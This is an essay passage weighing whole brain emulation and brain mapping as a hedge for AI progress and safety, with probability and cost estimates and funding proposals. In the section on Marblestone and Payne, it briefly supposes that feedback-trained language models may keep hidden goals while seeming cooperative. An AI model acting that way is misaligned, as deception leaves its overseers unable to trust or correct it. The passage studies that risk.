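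The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio, explained what a brain map could add in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that researchers can see every weight in a language model and still cannot explain its intelligence, so seeing every synapse might not help either. Marblestone replied that he wants to describe the brain as engineers describe an artificial network, by its architecture, learning rule, starting state and training data, which doesn't require decoding everything the brain has learned. A connectome would rule out many possible descriptions. It would show, for instance, whether the frontal cortex connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual ones. Neuroscientists could answer such questions with separate experiments, but that would take far longer.

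Recordings might help without a map. Marblestone described training an image classifier to predict both the label on a picture and the brain activity of someone looking at it:

L = L_label + λ · L_brain

The two terms are the errors in predicting the label and the brain activity, and λ sets how much the brain-activity error counts. Training this way might make the network represent pictures more like people do and handle unfamiliar ones better. But brain recordings are more expensive than labels. Marblestone thinks developers would already be training AI this way if every phone contained a brain scanner.

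Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) includes a proposal to film a mouse throughout its life, train an artificial network to reproduce its behaviour, and then scan its brain to check the result. The group estimated the cost at about $10 million. That looks low, since even optimists expect the brain map alone to cost more.

Marblestone accepted that brain mapping won't matter much if AI transforms the world within a couple of years. He guessed that it would take about ten, and thought that in that case low billions of dollars would be worth spending on brain mapping. He also admitted that he had not worked on AI since language models took off. AI agents have become much better at freelance work since that interview, which makes a stall in AI progress less likely and brain mapping less valuable as a hedge.

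### What a second route adds

Suppose, for illustration, that AI built without brain data has an 80 percent chance of reaching human level by some date, and the mapping route has a 20 percent chance by the same date. If the two outcomes are independent, both routes fail with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Pursuing both therefore gives an 84 percent chance of success, compared with 20 percent for waiting for maps alone.

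In reality the outcomes are probably not independent. Let A mean that AI without brain data succeeds, and B that the mapping route succeeds. Then:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The last term is the whole value of the hedge. It depends on how well mapping does when the other approach has failed, so mapping's overall chance of success can be misleading. That overall chance is 20 percent in every row of this table.

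| Chance that mapping succeeds if AI without brain data fails | Chance that mapping succeeds if AI without brain data succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 80% | 0 |
| 5% | about 24% | 81% | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 84% | 4 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 90% | 10 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 20 |

Funding brain emulation as a hedge would help a lot if AI stalled for lack of an idea that brains contain, such as a way to keep learning without forgetting. If a problem such as a financial crash or a war stopped both AI and emulation, the hedge would be of little use. Brain mapping depends on AI to trace neurons, but today's tracing software would still work if AI stopped improving.

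The example assumes that mapping takes nothing away from other AI research. If mapping diverted enough talent and money to cut the 80 percent chance to 75, the total would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80, and the gain would disappear. That seems unlikely while mapping costs so much less than AI companies spend on chips. A bigger problem is that the hedge may be unnecessary. If AI research has a 95 percent chance of succeeding without brain data, an independent mapping route with a 20 percent chance adds only one percentage point.

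### Emulated people as a safer kind of AI

A faithful copy of a kind person would presumably be kind, whereas an AI system trained from scratch might have goals that nobody intended. That is the main attraction of emulation for people worried about AI safety. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, added three more specific advantages:

- Psychologists already know a lot about people, so a project could choose whom to emulate carefully and design institutions that give emulations good incentives.
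- Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would help them to monitor later and less humanlike AI.
- Fast-running researchers would get more thinking done for a given amount of hardware, so they could rely more on theory and less on brute-force computing when they designed those later systems.

Salamon also mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought that emulation would make the arrival of human-level AI safer. People who attend such a workshop are probably already interested in emulation, so the poll is weak evidence of expert opinion.

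Interest revived as forecasters began to expect advanced AI sooner. In May 2023 about thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether they could speed up emulation enough to matter. Foresight Institute listed three conditions for this to work: human-level AI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a great deal, and doing so must not create new dangers.

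The participants disagreed widely about the second condition. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought that scanning one could take a year and cost less than $100 million, about a thousandth of the cost Schons later estimated. Another group wanted to model the brain's non-neuronal cells as well, and expected a complete model to take 50 years.

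### Timing, cost and trust

Critics of the safety hedge divide emulation into two problems, scanning a brain and working out the rules that its neurons follow. They consider scanning feasible but slow, because technicians have to process so much tissue. They are less confident about working out the rules. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds or seconds. They know much less about how it changes over hours and days, when genes switch on and synapses grow or disappear. They cannot follow those changes in full detail because the microscopes that would show it work only on dead tissue.

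An emulation without the slow rules might act like a person for seconds or minutes but could not learn. One with slightly wrong rules could be worse, because a copy of a trustworthy person might behave like that person on a powerful drug. This objection is central to the safety case because an emulation's trustworthiness depends on its accuracy.

Emulations may also arrive too late to influence how developers build the first human-level AI systems. Schons's optimistic forecast for a human emulation is the late 2040s, but many people who work on AI safety expect human-level AI within five or ten years.

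Emulations would also be expensive to run. If each of the 28,000 or so GPUs needed to hold the roadmap's level 4 model cost $2 an hour to rent, one emulation would cost $56,000 an hour, far more than employing the original person. At the workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation has to cost no more than other AI to be economically viable, and on these figures it would cost far more. Two of Salamon's three advantages depend on emulations running fast, but even the Fudan model's very simple neurons ran at least 65 times slower than real ones.

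Better hardware and simpler models could greatly reduce the cost. But even a perfect copy of a human brain might not be trustworthy. Some people abuse power, and an emulation that could copy itself and alter its own mind would be in a situation no human has faced. Developers can at least test an AI system on millions of cases before releasing it.

Critics conclude that emulation is unlikely to matter during the transition to human-level AI, and that spending money on it now is a poor way to reduce the risk. If human-level AI takes until the 2050s, their argument about timing becomes much weaker, but their arguments about cost and accuracy do not.

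### If advanced AI does the mapping

Emulation might instead come after human-level AI, as a result of it. Jain and Lichtman (2026) review two decades of progress in connectomics and argue that AI will drive much of the field's future progress, including better simulations of neural circuits. A system more capable than today's could take over proofreading, plan experiments and search for the rules of learning.

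It could not skip the laboratory work. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to test a rule. Staining and expanding tissue takes days for each block. A single microscope of the kind that LICONN used would need nearly 900,000 years to image a human brain. If a faster design imaged 56 times as many voxels a second at the same resolution, finishing in a year would still take:

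900,000 / 56 ≈ 16,000 microscopes

At $250,000 each, these would cost about $4 billion. A careful team would also test the whole process on mice first, because scanning destroys the brain and a missed measurement could not be recovered. Critics think the shortest plausible time from human-level AI to a human emulation is about six months, and that more than a year is more likely.

A year could be a long time if AI is improving quickly. The safety hedge therefore works best if governments agree to pause AI development and use the time to build emulations. Suppose that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and that emulations need T months. If earlier funding shortens the work by Δ months, it makes a difference only when the pause would have collapsed in that final stretch:

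P = e^(−h(T−Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ h · Δ · e^(−hT)

If emulations need a pause of T months, and the pause has a constant monthly risk h of collapsing, then having them ready Δ months sooner raises the chance of success by at most about Δ / (2.72 × T). The gain is largest when h = 1/T, because a very stable pause would last long enough anyway and a very fragile one would collapse before the emulations were ready. Critics guess that $100 million spent today would save about 0.3 months. If T is 12 months, that raises the chance of success by at most about 0.9 percentage points, even assuming the pause happens.

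The estimate of 0.3 months is the weakest number here. It is based on the assumption that advanced AI would quickly redo most of today's work. If early funding paid for slow experiments that AI could not speed up, such as comparing an emulation's memory with a living animal's over several months, it might save three months, and the gain could reach about 10 points.

Money also would not solve the problem of trust. If people do not trust the AI, they have little reason to trust an emulation that it has designed and checked. They would need tests they could run themselves, and researchers have not yet agreed on such tests even for a worm emulation.

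### The argument that emulation research does harm

Foresight Institute reports a concern that progress in emulation could speed up AI without making it safer, and notes that people had reached no consensus about this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emulating a whole person is very hard, so researchers will succeed with parts of the brain long before they succeed with all of it.
2. Some of those partial results, such as an accurate account of how the cortex learns, would be useful for building AI.
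3. AI companies have the money and staff to use them immediately.
4. Copying enough of the brain to get a useful ability is easier than copying enough to get human motives.
5. Research towards emulation therefore makes AI more capable first, and makes it safer only if it succeeds completely.

Machine learning could make this worse. If a team did not know how some neurons learn, it might fill the gap with an artificial learning rule that worked well. The resulting emulation would be more capable but less like the person it was supposed to copy.

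Flourish supports the third step, since it is a well-funded company that wants to turn studies of the cortex into better AI. It does not show that the research will succeed. The usual reply is that neuroscience has contributed very little to recent AI. If neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress, and $100 million is 7 percent of what the world spends each year on the relevant kind of neuroscience, then spending that much would bring advanced AI closer by:

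0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

This is reassuring about ordinary research, but an average over past work cannot rule out a rare breakthrough. The reply also undermines the case for funding brain research as insurance against a stall in AI, because research that could revive a stalled industry could also speed up one that had not stalled. If the research is harmless because it has little to teach AI developers, it would also provide little insurance.

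Another reply is that the danger depends on which part of the brain researchers study. The cortex learns most of what it does, so a map of an adult's cortex mainly shows what it has learned rather than how it learns. Deeper regions such as the hypothalamus contain inborn circuits for hunger, fear, parental care and other drives, and a map could reveal much more about how those circuits work. It would be safer to understand human motives before human learning.

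This distinction is useful but imprecise. Marblestone told Patel that he was especially interested in the deeper regions, partly for safety reasons. He also expects connectomes to help show whether the cortex learns by something like backpropagation, which is the kind of discovery that critics fear.

### Mapping motives instead of copying people

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a hedge against unsafe AI that does not require a human emulation. They point out that training language models on people's ratings of their answers shapes how the models behave but may leave hidden goals unchanged, much as a sociopath can learn to seem cooperative. Mammals have several inborn reward systems that compete with and restrain one another, and nobody has fully mapped them in any species.

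They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five brains with very different social instincts:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse;
- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs;
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to primates;
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies.

Comparing the brains of different mammals could show which circuits they share and which are associated with a particular way of living. AI researchers could then search those circuits for ideas about how to reward an AI system. The plan also has a medical purpose, because differences in long-range wiring may contribute to autism, schizophrenia and depression.

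The timetable is very ambitious. The project would publish images of about ten cubic millimetres in its first year and a complete map of a male mouse's brain, about fifty times as much tissue, by the end of the second year. It also assumes that the cost of a map will soon fall to about $30 million.

Even with a perfect set of maps, the hardest work would remain. The fly's modellers already knew which cells detect sugar and which move the mouthparts, but nobody has a comparable list for loyalty in voles. Engineers would also have to show that a reward system from an animal with a body and a family works in software. Unlike an attempt to emulate a person before AI becomes dangerous, this plan could partly succeed, because a single mouse map would be valuable to neuroscientists even if the rest failed.

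### Reasons that do not depend on AI risk

Schons began researching emulation to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He thought AI might share people's values if developers could transfer human thought and behaviour into it directly. In his essay for Asimov Press, he writes that he is now "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development", but he still wants emulation funded.

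His other reasons are mostly scientific. Researchers could test ideas about mental illness on an emulation before trying them on animals or people. They could study how the brain solves problems and use the solutions elsewhere. They could also alter an emulation in ways that would be impossible in a living brain, which might help them relate the firing of neurons to personality and consciousness. Such changes could raise serious ethical problems, because an emulation accurate enough to help explain suffering might itself be able to suffer.

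Carboncopies (2025), a non-profit that promotes emulation, also emphasises medicine and neuroscience. It says the main difficulty has moved from collecting data to building and checking models. It is creating artificial brains whose workings are completely known, so that researchers can test whether their methods recover those workings. It also helps run a $100,000 prize for the first team to read a non-trivial memory from a map of synapses alone. A winning entry would help settle whether a scan can preserve what a person knows.

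Projects like these are easier to justify than a rush to emulate a person, because they cost little and their results would be useful whether AI arrives early or late.

### What waiting would require

Funding brain mapping alongside AI development is very different from delaying AI until the maps are ready. A delay would require every leading developer to stop building more capable systems, probably for decades. Governments would have to stop new companies from taking their place, and rival countries would have to believe that the others were complying. Limiting computing power might not be enough, because algorithms keep improving. Someone would also have to decide whether the delay should end with a map of a mouse brain, a map of a human brain, or a working emulation.

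None of the funding proposals here includes this. Astera and Flourish are trying to build AI themselves. Marblestone and Payne want their maps to inform AI research while it continues. Some people concerned about AI risk have considered allowing emulations while banning other human-level AI, but they think such AI could be built without a brain map, since otherwise a ban would be unnecessary.

A pause in AI development on safety grounds would also slow brain mapping unless the rules exempted the AI software that traces neurons.
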